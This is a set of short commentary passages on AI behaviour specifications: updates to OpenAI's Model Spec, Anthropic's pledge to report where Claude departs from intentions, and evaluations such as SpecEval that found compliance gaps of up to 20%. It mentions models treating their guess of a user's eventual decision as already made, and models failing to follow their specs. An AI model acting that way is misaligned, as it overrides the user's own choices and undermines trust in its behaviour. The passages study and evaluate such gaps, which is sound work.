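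*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new passages saying that the model should consider how a user might respond to hearing about overlooked consequences or having longer to think. The model can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. One example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. Pausing is clearly sensible there, but much less clearly so for someone who has already put off leaving for three years. Mowshowitz thinks the new examples in general have obvious answers and give models little help with hard cases.

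In the web edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for example in the system cards for its models. OpenAI has released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes them. *SpecEval* (2025), a similar check by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave. It used the developers' own models as judges and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

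It is unclear whether any laboratory publishes a mirrored test for a lean towards the status quo. Checking answers one at a time against written rules is unlikely to reveal such a lean.
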